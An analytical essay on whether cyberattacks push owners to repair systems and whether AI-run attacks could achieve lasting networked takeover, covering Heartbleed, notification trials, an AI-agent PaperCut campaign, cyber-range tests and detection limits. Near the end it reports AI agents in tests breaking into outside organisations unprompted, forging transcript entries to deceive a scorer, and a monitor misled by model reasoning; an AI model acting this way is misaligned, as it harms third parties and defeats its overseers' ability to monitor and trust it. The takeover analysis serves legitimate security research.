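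Insurers have an interest in repair because they pay for some of the losses. After the ransomware losses of 2020 and 2021, many raised their prices and began to ask applicants for backups and a second proof of identity at login. These measures protect against many kinds of attack. But insurers can also turn away firms with poor security, so low losses among insured firms wouldn't show that the requirements had improved any firm's security. Firms without insurance, including many small ones, don't face these requirements.

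### Heartbleed and Log4Shell

Publicity can lead to very fast repair. On April 7, 2014, the developers of OpenSSL, software that secures connections to many websites, disclosed a flaw called Heartbleed. It let strangers read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords and secret keys. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimate in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) that the flaw initially affected 24 to 55 percent of the secure websites among the million most popular.

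All but five of the 100 most popular sites were safe within a day, and all of the top 500 were safe within two days. Among HTTPS sites in the top million, 11.5 percent were vulnerable two days after disclosure and 3.1 percent were by June 4. Most of the drop came in the first two weeks, and the share hardly changed after that.

Attacks can't have prompted the first of these repairs. Durumeric and colleagues searched recorded traffic from three research networks and a decoy server and found no attempts to exploit Heartbleed until about 21 hours after its disclosure. Owners of large sites were responding to the prospect of attacks and to worldwide news coverage that few flaws receive.

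The machines that were still vulnerable also differed from those that owners had fixed. Less than three weeks after disclosure, 56 percent of the vulnerable machines were embedded devices, which are small computers built into other equipment. The researchers thought many of their administrators had no way to install a patch.

Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021, was harder to repair because it was in Log4j, a component inside thousands of other programs. Owners often didn't know they had Log4j. Tenable reported that the vulnerable share of machines had fallen from about 10 percent to 2.5 percent by October 2022. But on 29 percent of the vulnerable machines, the flaw had returned after a complete repair, which can happen when someone installs another program containing the old component. A US government review board predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade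 or longer.

### Trials of direct warnings

Three weeks after Heartbleed became public, Durumeric and colleagues ran a controlled trial with the servers that were still unpatched. They found 4,648 email contacts responsible for about 213,000 servers and split the contacts at random into two groups. They warned one group on April 28 and the other on May 7. The table compares this trial with the German one and a French study, *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (Vallet and Monnier, 2026).

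| Study | What the warnings covered | With a warning | Without a warning | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durumeric and colleagues | About 213,000 servers open to Heartbleed | 39.5% of contacts had begun repairs | 26.8% | 8 days |
| Hennig and colleagues | 581 hacked websites | 40–42 days to clean up, on average | 51.6 days | 8 weeks |
| Vallet and Monnier | 79 serious findings at French maritime organisations | 52% fixed | 54% fixed | 8 months |

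The Heartbleed warnings worked quickly. After one day, 20.6 percent of the warned contacts had begun repairs, compared with 10.8 percent of the unwarned contacts. This gap of 9.8 points grew to only 12.7 points after eight days. The unwarned contacts were then warned too, and both groups reached about 57 percent within a couple of weeks, so the trial couldn't measure how long the benefit would have lasted. The trial also overstates the repair, because a contact counted as soon as one of its listed servers was safe, even if it ran hundreds.

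All 17 operators who answered a survey had already known about Heartbleed and done some work on it. Most often, they had missed the servers the warnings identified or didn't control them directly. The warnings probably helped by pointing out particular machines.

Vallet and Monnier examined 129 shipping companies, ports and related organisations in March 2026, sent reports about 43 of their internet domains, and checked again in November. Owners had fixed 23 of 44 serious problems where a report was sent and 19 of 35 where none was. Reports weren't sent at random, and the researchers may have missed some recipients. The samples were also so small that the reports could have raised the repair rate by as much as 20 percentage points without the effect showing up in the results. Still, the similar repair rates are what one would expect if warnings mainly speed up repairs that owners would have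 made within a few months anyway.

Warnings about less famous flaws get a weaker response. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025) reviews a 2016 trial that covered about 310,000 machines, including industrial control systems, misconfigured firewalls and servers that attackers could use to flood other people's networks. In each of the trial's groups, at most 18 percent of the problems were repaired.

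Warnings lead to more repairs when ignoring them has consequences. Hennig and colleagues describe an earlier German trial on websites that broke privacy rules, in which repair rates ranged from 33.9 to 76.3 percent depending on the sender, the wording and whether the warning came by letter or email. Mentioning possible fines raised the rate. In another case, browser makers were about to stop trusting certain certificates, the files that let a website prove its identity, so browsers would soon have rejected the sites that used them. After 40 days, about 90 percent of the affected sites had replaced their certificates, whether or not researchers had contacted them.

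An internet provider can impose a similar consequence by quarantining a vulnerable customer, which means cutting off their connection until the problem is fixed. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, studied this approach because ordinary warnings had disappointing results, and Hennig and colleagues list it among the measures that can raise repair rates. But it depends on companies being willing to use it, and according to *Behind the Curtain* (2025), many companies that host websites neither watch closely for abuse nor enforce repair.

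### Microsoft after the worms

The best evidence that attacks lead to repair is Microsoft's response to the worms of 2001 to 2003. The worms led to the security push that Jason Healey recalls, and much of its benefit reached users through Service Pack 2, a free update to Windows XP released in August 2004. The update switched on XP's firewall, which had originally been off by default, and pressed owners to accept automatic updates.

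The firewall blocked incoming connections the computer hadn't requested, so a worm usually couldn't reach a flawed Windows program behind it, even if neither Microsoft nor the owner knew about the flaw yet. Microsoft had also restricted which built-in programs would accept commands from anonymous users. In August 2005, a worm called Zotob used a flaw that existed in both Windows 2000 and Windows XP. It spread among Windows 2000 machines, but Microsoft explained in its bulletin on the flaw that nobody could exploit it remotely on XP with Service Pack 2.

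The repair worked because Windows ran on more than nine in ten personal computers, so one company could change the settings on hundreds of millions of machines. Automatic updates let Microsoft deliver later repairs to owners who had never heard of the flaws. Microsoft also had a reason to pay for the work, because it suffered when Windows had a bad reputation.

Many machines were missing patches that were already available when Conficker and WannaCry arrived. Many organisations delay automatic updates so they can test them first. Conficker could also infect patched machines through shared folders and USB sticks.

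The case also depended on attacks that everybody noticed. Profit-seeking criminals often do better when a system's owner notices nothing, so vendors such as Microsoft get far fewer complaints about their attacks.

### Owners with no reason or no way to repair

An owner who weighs only money will repair a system if the repair costs less than the loss it prevents:

C < p × L

C is the cost of the repair, including any downtime, p is the reduction in the chance of a successful attack, and L is the part of the damage that falls on the owner. Suppose stopping a pump to update its controller would cost a waterworks $20,000. If the update lowers the chance of an attack that would cost the waterworks $5 million by one in 1,000, it saves the waterworks $5,000 on average, so the waterworks waits. If customers and neighbours would lose another $45 million, the update would be worth $50,000 to everyone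 together, but the waterworks would still have no financial reason to make it.

L is close to zero for hijacked home cameras. A camera in the Mirai botnet kept working for its owner while it helped knock other people's websites offline. Some governments have since made manufacturers responsible for security instead. California (from 2020) and the UK (from 2024) banned shared factory passwords on new connected devices, which protects buyers who never change their settings but not the owners of cameras already installed.

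Sometimes nobody can reach the person who could make the repair. *Make notifications great again* describes several large campaigns to warn operators of vulnerable name servers, which help computers find websites. The researchers struggled to find contact details at that scale, but operators who received a warning repaired their servers more often. In other cases the owner is willing to make the repair, but no patch will come because the maker has shut down or stopped supporting the product.

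The value of p is also a guess, usually based on past attacks. Owners of obscure equipment have seen few attacks because criminals had little to gain, so they estimate a low p and put off the work. That may have been sensible at the time, but it becomes a bad decision if attacks get cheaper. An intruder who goes unnoticed gives the owner no new evidence to correct the estimate. For example, Volt Typhoon's intrusions into American utilities caused no outage that would have alerted anyone.

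### Closing one hole or strengthening the whole system

Most of the repairs in these studies closed a single known flaw. A school that installs a patch for its print server is safe from attacks on that flaw, but an attacker who knows a different flaw can still get in. Switching on a firewall, removing unused programs and separating networks can also stop attacks on flaws that nobody has found yet. The hardening argument is that surviving systems will resist attackers who find new ways in, so it depends on a good deal of this general hardening.

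Heartbleed led to much more of the narrow kind of repair. Of the servers that Durumeric and colleagues found vulnerable two days after disclosure, 73 percent had the patch within a month. Because attackers might have copied the servers' secret keys, owners should also have replaced their certificates, but only 10 percent of the vulnerable sites did so. Of the sites that replaced their certificates, 14 percent reused the old key and so gained nothing. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014) found that owners had not reissued over 73 percent of vulnerable certificates after three weeks.

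Forward secrecy, a way of setting up secure connections that prevents someone who steals a server's key from decoding traffic recorded earlier, would have been a more general improvement. In May 2014, 44 percent of the connections the researchers observed used it. The share had been growing slowly before Heartbleed, grew no faster in the month of the disclosure, and then barely changed until August.

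The French maritime organisations also show that repairs don't always bring lasting improvement. Over eight months they fixed 42 serious problems, but 18 new ones appeared. Some of these changes may reflect differences between the two scans, but new servers and software do bring new flaws.

Attacks have demonstrably made ordinary Windows computers harder to break into, even through some flaws that were unknown at the time. Under the threat of attack, the largest websites and US federal agencies repair publicised flaws much faster than most others, and the agencies also face a deadline. Home routers improved where an internet provider could patch them remotely, as Deutsche Telekom did after the Mirai attack of November 2016. The evidence that attacks lead to repair is much weaker for small websites, embedded devices and unsupported equipment, many of which have stayed vulnerable for years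 under constant attack.

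## What AI-run attacks have achieved so far

An attack on print servers provides the best evidence yet on whether systems that have survived human criminals also resist automated attackers. On August 27, 2026, PaperCut, which makes software for managing printers and copiers, published a notice about two flaws in the versions that customers run on their own servers. By the afternoon of September 2, an attacker directing hundreds of AI agents had broken into at least 440 of those servers, nearly half of them in education.

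### The PaperCut campaign

The security company GreyNoise had been watching the attacker, who probably speaks Russian, since early July because of attacks on other companies' network equipment. The agents ran inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, but used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek instead of an OpenAI model. A person stayed in charge, and at one point the agents stopped and requested permission to continue.

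The attacker opened an empty workspace at 14:44 UTC on Monday, August 31. Just under four hours later, the agents had a working exploit and had used it on a first victim, in Australia. Two hours and twenty minutes after that, they controlled a domain administrator account there. Such an account controls all the computers in an organisation's Windows network, so an intruder can use it to copy or lock nearly everything.

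The mass attack began at 08:30 on Tuesday. The agents got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 within an hour. By the end of the day they had entered more than 223 servers, and they reached the last ones at 15:45 on Wednesday. GreyNoise could name 395 of the organisations, in 48 countries. Over the whole 31 hours the agents averaged about 14 servers an hour, far slower than in the first 26 seconds. The success rate is harder to estimate because the attacker revised the target list several times. An early version held 1,005 addresses.

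PaperCut had already released fixed versions, but owners had very little time to install them. A school technician in England who read the notice on Friday had only that working day to update before the mass attack began on Tuesday morning, because Monday was a public holiday.

The agents solved some problems without help. On Tuesday afternoon they found and fixed a bug in their own program, then carried on stealing login details. They were less reliable at following instructions. The attacker had told them to avoid 28 countries, including Russia and China, but GreyNoise's count includes 20 servers in eight of the 28, with nine of the servers in South Africa. GreyNoise doesn't know why the agents didn't avoid those countries.

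### From 440 servers to 12 organisations

A break-in at a print server is only the start of a serious attack. The table shows how far the agents got afterwards.

| | Servers entered | Login details taken | Deeper system or network secrets taken | Domain administrator control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 204 | 129 (63%) | 67 (33%) | 7 (3.4%) |
| All other sectors | 236 | 151 (64%) | 80 (34%) | 5 (2.1%) |
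| Total | 440 | 280 (64%) | 147 (33%) | 12 (2.7%) |

Schools and universities did about as well as other victims once the agents were inside, and the difference between 7 and 5 is too small to mean much. GreyNoise thinks education had so many break-ins mainly because many of PaperCut's customers are schools and universities.

The last column might suggest that 97 percent of the networks stopped the agents before they gained full control. But the attacker didn't follow up every break-in right away, and may have left some alone. GreyNoise saw delays of several days between entry and domain administrator control, and attributes them entirely to the attacker's inaction. If f is the share of break-ins that the attacker followed up, and s is the share of those follow-ups that succeeded, then

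12 = 440 × f × s

and f × s is 2.7 percent. If the attacker followed up all 440 break-ins, only 2.7 percent of the attempts succeeded, and the networks were fairly resistant. If the attacker followed up only 24, half of the attempts succeeded. The totals fit both cases.

The timing supports the second explanation. GreyNoise's timeline appears to place eight of the 12 successes in the first hour of the mass attack. If so, the agents gained full control at about one in ten of the organisations they entered in that hour, and at about one in 90 of the rest. The later victims are very unlikely to have been nine times better defended, so much of the difference probably came from how much attention the attacker paid to each group. Where the agents gained full control, they took between 5 and 144 minutes, including seven minutes at one American high school.

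The number may also be lower because GreyNoise and several incident-response companies worked around the clock to warn victims, some of whom may have shut the attacker out before any follow-up. The count is slightly uncertain, because the timeline describes domain administrator control at the first Australian victim, while the table by country shows none in Australia.

It is also unclear how much harm followed. GreyNoise couldn't tell whether the attacker planned to sell the access to other criminals or to use it for theft or ransomware.

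At least one target's defenses stopped the agents. On Tuesday afternoon they attacked a server that the attacker believed was vulnerable, but a Cloudflare web application firewall, which filters requests before they reach the server, blocked them. GreyNoise concludes that ordinary hardening still works against AI-assisted attackers. One case is weak evidence for that, since an attacker with hundreds of easier targets had little reason to spend hours trying to get around the firewall.

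### What the attacks of 2023 had prepared

Human criminals had attacked the same product three years earlier. According to the FBI and CISA's *Malicious Actors Exploit CVE-2023-27350 in PaperCut MF and NG* (2023), PaperCut released a patch in March 2023, and criminals began exploiting the flaw in mid-April. In early May, a ransomware gang broke into the networks of schools and other educational organisations, and in some cases stole data and encrypted the victims' systems. The education sector ran about 68 percent of the US PaperCut servers reachable from the internet. SecurityWeek also reports that the ransomware group Cl0p and hackers working for Iran used the same flaw. These two US government agencies had thus warned PaperCut's customers, especially schools, that criminals were interested in their print servers.

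How much this experience helped in 2026 depends on how each owner had responded. Owners who installed the 2023 patch but left their servers exposed to the internet gained no protection, because the patch didn't fix the two flaws of 2026. But the FBI and CISA had also told owners who couldn't patch to block access to the server from the internet. Owners who did so and kept the block in place would have been out of reach of the 2026 campaign, which targeted servers that anyone on the internet could contact.

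By August 27, 2026, both owners' servers had survived 2023 and three more years of constant scanning. That record therefore could not distinguish the exposed servers that were later compromised from the ones attackers could not reach.

The two episodes don't show that AI agents did better than people. The FBI and CISA gave no count of victims. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, found fewer than 2,000 vulnerable PaperCut servers on the internet in April 2023, but nobody knows how many of them were broken into. Attacks started sooner after disclosure in 2026, four days after the notice compared with at least two weeks after the patch in 2023. AI may have helped attackers move faster, but several groups attacked the BeyondTrust flaw within a week of its disclosure in February 2026, and nothing in Google's account of that case requires AI.

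To find out whether owners learned anything from the earlier attacks, someone would have to check whether PaperCut customers that criminals breached in 2023 fared better or worse in 2026 than similar customers that were not breached.

### A zero-day that criminals developed with AI

A few months before the PaperCut attack, Google caught criminals preparing to exploit a flaw that, unlike the PaperCut ones, was not yet public. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. Several prominent criminals had together planned a large-scale attack on users of a popular open-source administration tool. Their exploit bypassed the tool's two-factor authentication, though they would still have needed a valid password for each victim. Google alerted the tool's maker and thinks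 it may have stopped the criminals before they used the exploit.

Google has high confidence that a language model helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, because the code contains long explanatory notes of the sort that language models write and a severity score that the model apparently invented. Google doubts that the model was its own Gemini. The style of the code is better evidence that a model helped write the exploit than that one helped find the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the exploit.

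The kind of flaw may matter more than who found it. The program worked as intended, except that its developer had built in a mistaken assumption about whom to trust. Conventional testing tools look mostly for crashes and dangerous handling of data, so they tend to miss such errors, which can remain in a program for years. Google thinks leading models are increasingly good at spotting them, although the models still struggle with the complicated permission rules in large companies' software.

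Google also describes a North Korean group that sent a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known vulnerabilities and test exploits for them. Google believes the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI. Such a collection would weaken the pattern that Allodi and colleagues found, in which attackers keep using one old exploit because a new one takes so much work.

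Attackers who depend on a company's model can lose access to it. The security company ESET discovered PROMPTSPY, Android spyware that sent Google's Gemini model a description of the screen and received instructions on where to tap. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it. An attacker who runs a freely available model on their own computers doesn't face that risk.

### More attacks in autumn 2026

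By November, AI-assisted attacks had become common enough for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to warn about them publicly. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked increase since September, affecting organisations in several sectors. The attackers used AI-agent tools that security professionals had written to test their clients' defences, and ran them on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. One of these tools was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

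The centre found nothing new in the weaknesses these attackers used, and no capability in their tools that a typical attacker couldn't already get. The difference was that the agents worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned immediately from their failures and cost little to run. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the post that announced the rise, explains that an agent can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

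The NCSC published no figures for the rise. Three weeks earlier, British officials had said that the number of newly found flaws was surging, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both statements could be true if some criminals were using new tools to carry out familiar attacks. The agents are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect. This helps defenders, but AI-assisted attacks may therefore make up a larger share of detected attacks than of all attacks.

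The NCSC said good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This supports part of the third premise, because it means defences that stop people mostly stop AI agents too. But it also implies that the victims lacked those defences, even though criminals had been attacking connected systems for decades. On November 3, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, similarly blamed the danger on vulnerabilities that organisations had "tolerated for far too long".

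### Hutchins's objections

In a MalwareTech article of September 2026, Marcus Hutchins argues that security companies with AI products to sell have exaggerated the threat from AI. For example, news sites and security firms spent weeks discussing PromptLock, "the first AI-powered ransomware". It turned out to be a research project at a New York university, and no criminal had ever used it.

He points out that language models are among the slowest forms of automation. WannaCry could have infected hundreds of machines in the time a chatbot takes to answer a greeting. The PaperCut campaign supports his point about speed, since 78 organisations in an hour is very slow compared with the worms of 2001 to 2017. But a worm does the same thing to every machine, while the PaperCut agents also wrote the exploit, repaired their own program and moved through individual networks. Comparing infection rates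 leaves out most of what they did.

Hutchins also argues that most criminals don't need AI. They can buy malware, spam runs and access to company networks from specialists, usually at a lower price and in better quality than they could build with a model. Attackers were also getting faster before AI arrived. The security company CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to get from a first foothold to another machine or to greater privileges. The average had been falling steadily since 2021 and reached 29 minutes in 2025, when the fastest case took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike also reported 89 percent more attacks by groups that use AI, but Hutchins sees little evidence that these groups caused the drop in breakout time.

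In the post *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, security practitioner Sanabria (2026) agrees that opportunistic criminals hardly need new flaws while years-old ones keep them "well fed". He had seen no increase in the use of zero-days, but Google's count, published two weeks later, shows one.

Unlike Hutchins, Sanabria expects criminals to take up AI quickly once it can do the whole job, because they avoid extra work. One of Hutchins's own observations supports this. Hutchins believes that the work between gaining a first foothold and controlling a whole network varies so little that a simple script could do most of it, and that criminals haven't needed to write one. If the effort of building that automation is all that stopped them, an agent that builds it in an afternoon removes the obstacle.

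Hutchins wrote that automated attacks by AI were still extremely rare. The NCSC's "marked rise" covers the weeks since then. The two claims are compatible because attacks can rise markedly from a very low level and still be rare.

### From three successes in ten to success every time

Hutchins's best evidence came from a test by the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that examines advanced AI models. In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated small-company network. According to Hutchins, the model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The institute had planted a weak route for the model to find, and the network had no security products or human defenders.

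He estimated the cost at $2,500 to $12,500 per attempt, depending on how much text the model took in and how much it produced. Because seven in ten attempts failed, each success cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000, enough to hire several human intruders. He noted that the success rate was still climbing when the budget ran out.

Newer models have exceeded these figures. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), published on December 1, reports that two OpenAI models took over a harder network in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

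| Model | Test network | Successful runs | Median time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Not given | $2,500–12,500 per attempt (Hutchins's estimate) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 (median) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 (median) |

The new network, Zero Energy, imitates the office network of a company that does sensitive research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that nobody had planted a way in, so the models had to find routes that the designers had not intended. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its earlier networks.

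The model's twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of a high success rate on this network. If the true rate were 78 percent, twelve successes in a row would happen only about 5 percent of the time (0.78^12), so the rate is probably higher. But all twelve runs were on the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of how the model would do elsewhere.

A success costs $168, between about a fiftieth and a 250th of what Hutchins calculated for Mythos Preview, so hiring people is no longer obviously cheaper. At the $50 an hour used earlier for the village dentist, $168 buys less than three and a half hours of a person's time.

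Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's limits. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no team watching it or responding to alarms. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left the models fewer ways in but also less to search through. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. OpenAI sells the more permissive version only to approved security specialists and monitors its use.

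A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had planned. They had no login details, but they started roughly where an intruder would be after a first break-in. The test therefore shows little about breaking in from outside, which the institute will test separately in the next version. The error also made it a better test of the stage that mattered most in the PaperCut campaign, going from a foothold to control of the whole network.

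The absence of defenders may matter more. A median run of 15.4 hours would give an alert security team plenty of time to notice, and the NCSC finds that today's AI agents generate a lot of detectable activity. But many organisations couldn't use that time. Hutchins reports that getting from the first alarm to a finished clean-up often takes days, because several departments have to agree on what to do. A school with one technician probably has nobody watching overnight.

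The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". Other tests show that the same models still fail at many tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes trials in which the model looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14 and 17 percent in each of the three lower groups, so the scores had at least doubled, but the newer model still usually failed against well-made products.

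None of these trials had people attack the same targets under the same conditions, which would be the cleanest test of the third premise. Thesis9 points out that the five months people spent on Zero Energy went into building the network. Some news coverage compared those months with the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, but that comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

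### What AI changes and what it leaves alone

In the PaperCut campaign and the Zero Energy runs, AI reduced the same kind of human work. Programs could already break into thousands of machines without help, but someone still had to write the exploit and then explore each victim's network. In the PaperCut campaign, one attacker finished the exploit in an afternoon, and the agents explored the networks of several organisations within an hour. The DeepSeek model was probably weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, yet it took over a high school's network in minutes, which suggests that some real networks are far easier to take over than Zero Energy.

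Cheaper work of this kind can make smaller targets worth attacking. In the earlier invented example, a ransomware crew expected $500 from the village dentist but would have spent $1,000 on labour. If the attack instead cost $168, the median for Zero Energy, the crew would gain $332, and a dentist's network is probably much simpler than Zero Energy. Criminals can't readily get the model that achieved that cost, but AI capabilities can change within months. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt, and its successor succeeded every time four months later.

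Agents can also adapt, which matters for systems that stayed intact because the usual exploits didn't work on them. A fixed program fails on an unfamiliar configuration and moves to the next address, but an agent can look for another way in, as the Astra models did on a network with no deliberately planted weakness.

Other things have changed little. An agent still needs a flaw or a valid login, so patches, filters and keeping servers off the internet stop it as they would stop a person. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without changing what they want. Criminals still have to turn access into money. The PaperCut attacker had hundreds of agents available but still left some victims for days before going further, for reasons that are unclear.

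The third premise is therefore only partly right. Measures that keep out skilled people mostly keep out AI agents too, but a system's survival was never good evidence that its owner had taken those measures. Survival could gradually become better evidence. In the earlier example of the school's print server, competent attacks were so rare that a hardened server was hardly more likely to survive the year than a weak one. If AI agents raised the yearly chance of such an attack to one in two, the hardened server would be twice as likely as the weak one to survive one year, and eight times as likely to survive three. Surviving three years would then be real evidence of good security, but by then attackers would have broken into seven in eight of the weak servers.

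## From many break-ins to lasting control

An attacker who had broken into seven in eight weakly defended servers would still have to keep them. The fourth premise of the hardening argument, that a networked takeover is infeasible, therefore depends on how long an intruder can stay in control as well as on how many machines it can enter. Once break-ins and recoveries balance,

machines held = machines entered per day × average days held

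Suppose a country has 100 million computers, and a takeover means holding half of them. If owners recover a machine after 10 days on average, the attacker has to break into 5 million machines every day to keep 50 million. If recovery takes 500 days, 100,000 a day would be enough. The agents in the PaperCut campaign broke into about 340 servers a day during the campaign. At that pace, with recovery after 10 days, the number of machines the attacker holds would level off at about 3,400.

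The formula treats all machines as equal, although a bank's central computer matters more than a thousand cameras. But it separates two claims that writers on this subject often merge when they argue that takeover is infeasible. One is that an intruder would get into few machines, and the other is that the intruder would soon lose them.

### Varied systems and demanding flaws

No single exploit works on everything, and this variety kept most past outbreaks small relative to the whole internet.

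But variety also makes defence harder. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, observes that the systems behind services such as water and transport are so complex, varied and numerous that defending them all well is difficult. A waterworks with unusual equipment is safe from a worm written for Windows, but it may have nobody who knows how to secure that equipment. Variety is more likely to slow an attacker that adapts to each target than to stop it.

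Contributors to AI-safety forums also argue, on more technical grounds, that famous flaws can be hard to exploit. One of their examples is Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips that can let a program change data it isn't allowed to access. An attacker has to know exactly which hardware and software the target has, run a program on it, and have enough uninterrupted time without crashing the machine. Some computers also correct such errors, or compare their results with those of duplicate computers. If an attack needs eight conditions, and each holds on half of all computers independently of the others, it works on only one computer in 256 (0.5^8). Real conditions tend to occur together, so the true share could be higher, but still far below what the headlines suggest.

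This is a good reason to discount alarming reports about exotic flaws, but it has little bearing on ordinary computers, because attackers rarely need exotic flaws to get into them. The PaperCut agents, for example, used flaws in common office software. The same writers accept that consumer systems are vulnerable, and their examples of nearly unhackable machines are satellites and other specialized equipment with fixed programs and very limited connections.

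### How much computing power an attacker would need

*AI Can Hack Everything?* (Ivezic, 2026), by a consultant who has worked in security for three decades, argues that attacking everything would take more computing power than exists. When Anthropic used a Mythos model to search the operating system OpenBSD for flaws, about a thousand runs cost just under $20,000. Businesses use hundreds of thousands of different programs, and searching 300,000 of them this thoroughly would cost about $6 billion. Ivezic concludes that AI models could not break into millions of systems at once, because nobody has built enough of the chips that run the best models.

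A million attacks would need far less hardware if they did not all run simultaneously. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against the UK's test network Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A million such runs would cost $168 million and, spread over 30 days, would need about 21,000 agents running at any one time. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for a single set of experiments in July 2026, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems. So the hardware for a slower campaign probably exists, but it belongs to a few companies that can refuse to run such a job. The price also comes from a test with no human defenders.

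A shortage of computing power would hinder lasting control much more than it would hinder break-ins. A rough assumption is that keeping control of a network while its owner resists takes one agent working continuously, at the same price of about $11 an hour. Holding a million networks would then take a million agents, 47 times as many as breaking into them over a month, and cost nearly $8 billion a month. This overstates the cost where owners haven't noticed the break-in and so aren't resisting.

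Ivezic worries more about a worm built with AI's help than about AI attacking targets one by one. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions reported on an experimental worm driven by a freely available model running on a single chip. It spread through a test network of 33 machines and adapted to each one. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61 percent) on the three machines whose flaws became public after the model was trained.

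The researchers put known flaws in the network, did not divide it into separate parts, and installed no active defences. Even so, the worm took about five days to reach half of the machines, whereas Slammer spread worldwide in minutes. A security team that was monitoring the network would have time to react in five days, and Ivezic thinks that patches, separated networks and working monitoring would stop a worm like this.

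### Weak devices

Most devices in botnets are cheap, and a leading AI model needs a great deal of memory. Such a model might take up 5 terabytes even when compressed, according to one estimate from a forum discussion. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold about a three-hundredth of that. On this argument, an AI system that moved from its developer's data centre to hijacked computers would become much less capable, so it would have little reason to move.

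The argument is persuasive for the largest models and for home devices, but weaker for smaller models, such as the one that drove the Toronto worm. It also does not apply to disruption, since the cameras and video recorders that Mirai hijacked were powerful enough for that. An AI system that stayed on its developer's hardware would not need hijacked devices to run, which is one reason researchers have studied what AI agents could do inside AI companies.

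### How soon victims notice

Detection and clean-up are the best-supported obstacles to lasting control, as the fate of Conficker's botnet suggests.

A single discovery can end an intrusion, so an intruder who wants to stay in a network has to keep avoiding detection. This nearly reverses the common security saying that an attacker needs only one success while a defender has to stop every attempt, which Lohn lists among nine arguments for the attacker's advantage. If a network's owner has a 1 percent chance of noticing the intruder on any given day, the intruder has only a 2.6 percent chance of going unnoticed for a year (0.99^365). In a campaign against 1,000 such networks, at least one owner would almost certainly notice on the first day.

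Discovering one intrusion doesn't end the other 999, however. Somebody has to work out that they are connected, find the other victims and persuade them to act. Several companies worked around the clock to do this for the 440 PaperCut servers. Responding to a campaign against a million organisations would take far more people, and the earlier trials of email warnings give little reason to expect that most small owners would act quickly.

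During tests in 2026, AI systems broke into outside organisations without being told to, as METR reported in August and Anthropic (2026) in September. These cases offer some early evidence on how soon people notice an AI intruder. OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on July 11. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, Hugging Face locked out the last of them on July 13. OpenAI noticed only on July 19, after other agents had gained access to one of its own computing clusters.

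The agents held the network for only two days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company revoked the affected passwords and access keys, began replacing others as a precaution, and changed its alarms so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week. But most of the agents had already stopped on July 12, and METR doesn't know why. The clean-up therefore didn't fully test whether defenders could remove an intruder that was trying to stay.

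AI developers have had more trouble noticing what their own models did. Anthropic did not find one of its four incidents, from January 2026, until August, because its first search of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) had not covered it. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. When it tested its monitoring systems on the incidents, its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst case, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated.

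Records can also be wrong. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face incident contained false entries that the agents had created. The false entries were all small-scale, and the agents meant them to deceive an automated scorer rather than human investigators.

Public cases include only the intrusions that someone noticed, and quiet ones such as Volt Typhoon's are the easiest to miss. The average time intruders keep access is therefore uncertain, and probably longer than these cases suggest.

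### Manual work and disconnection

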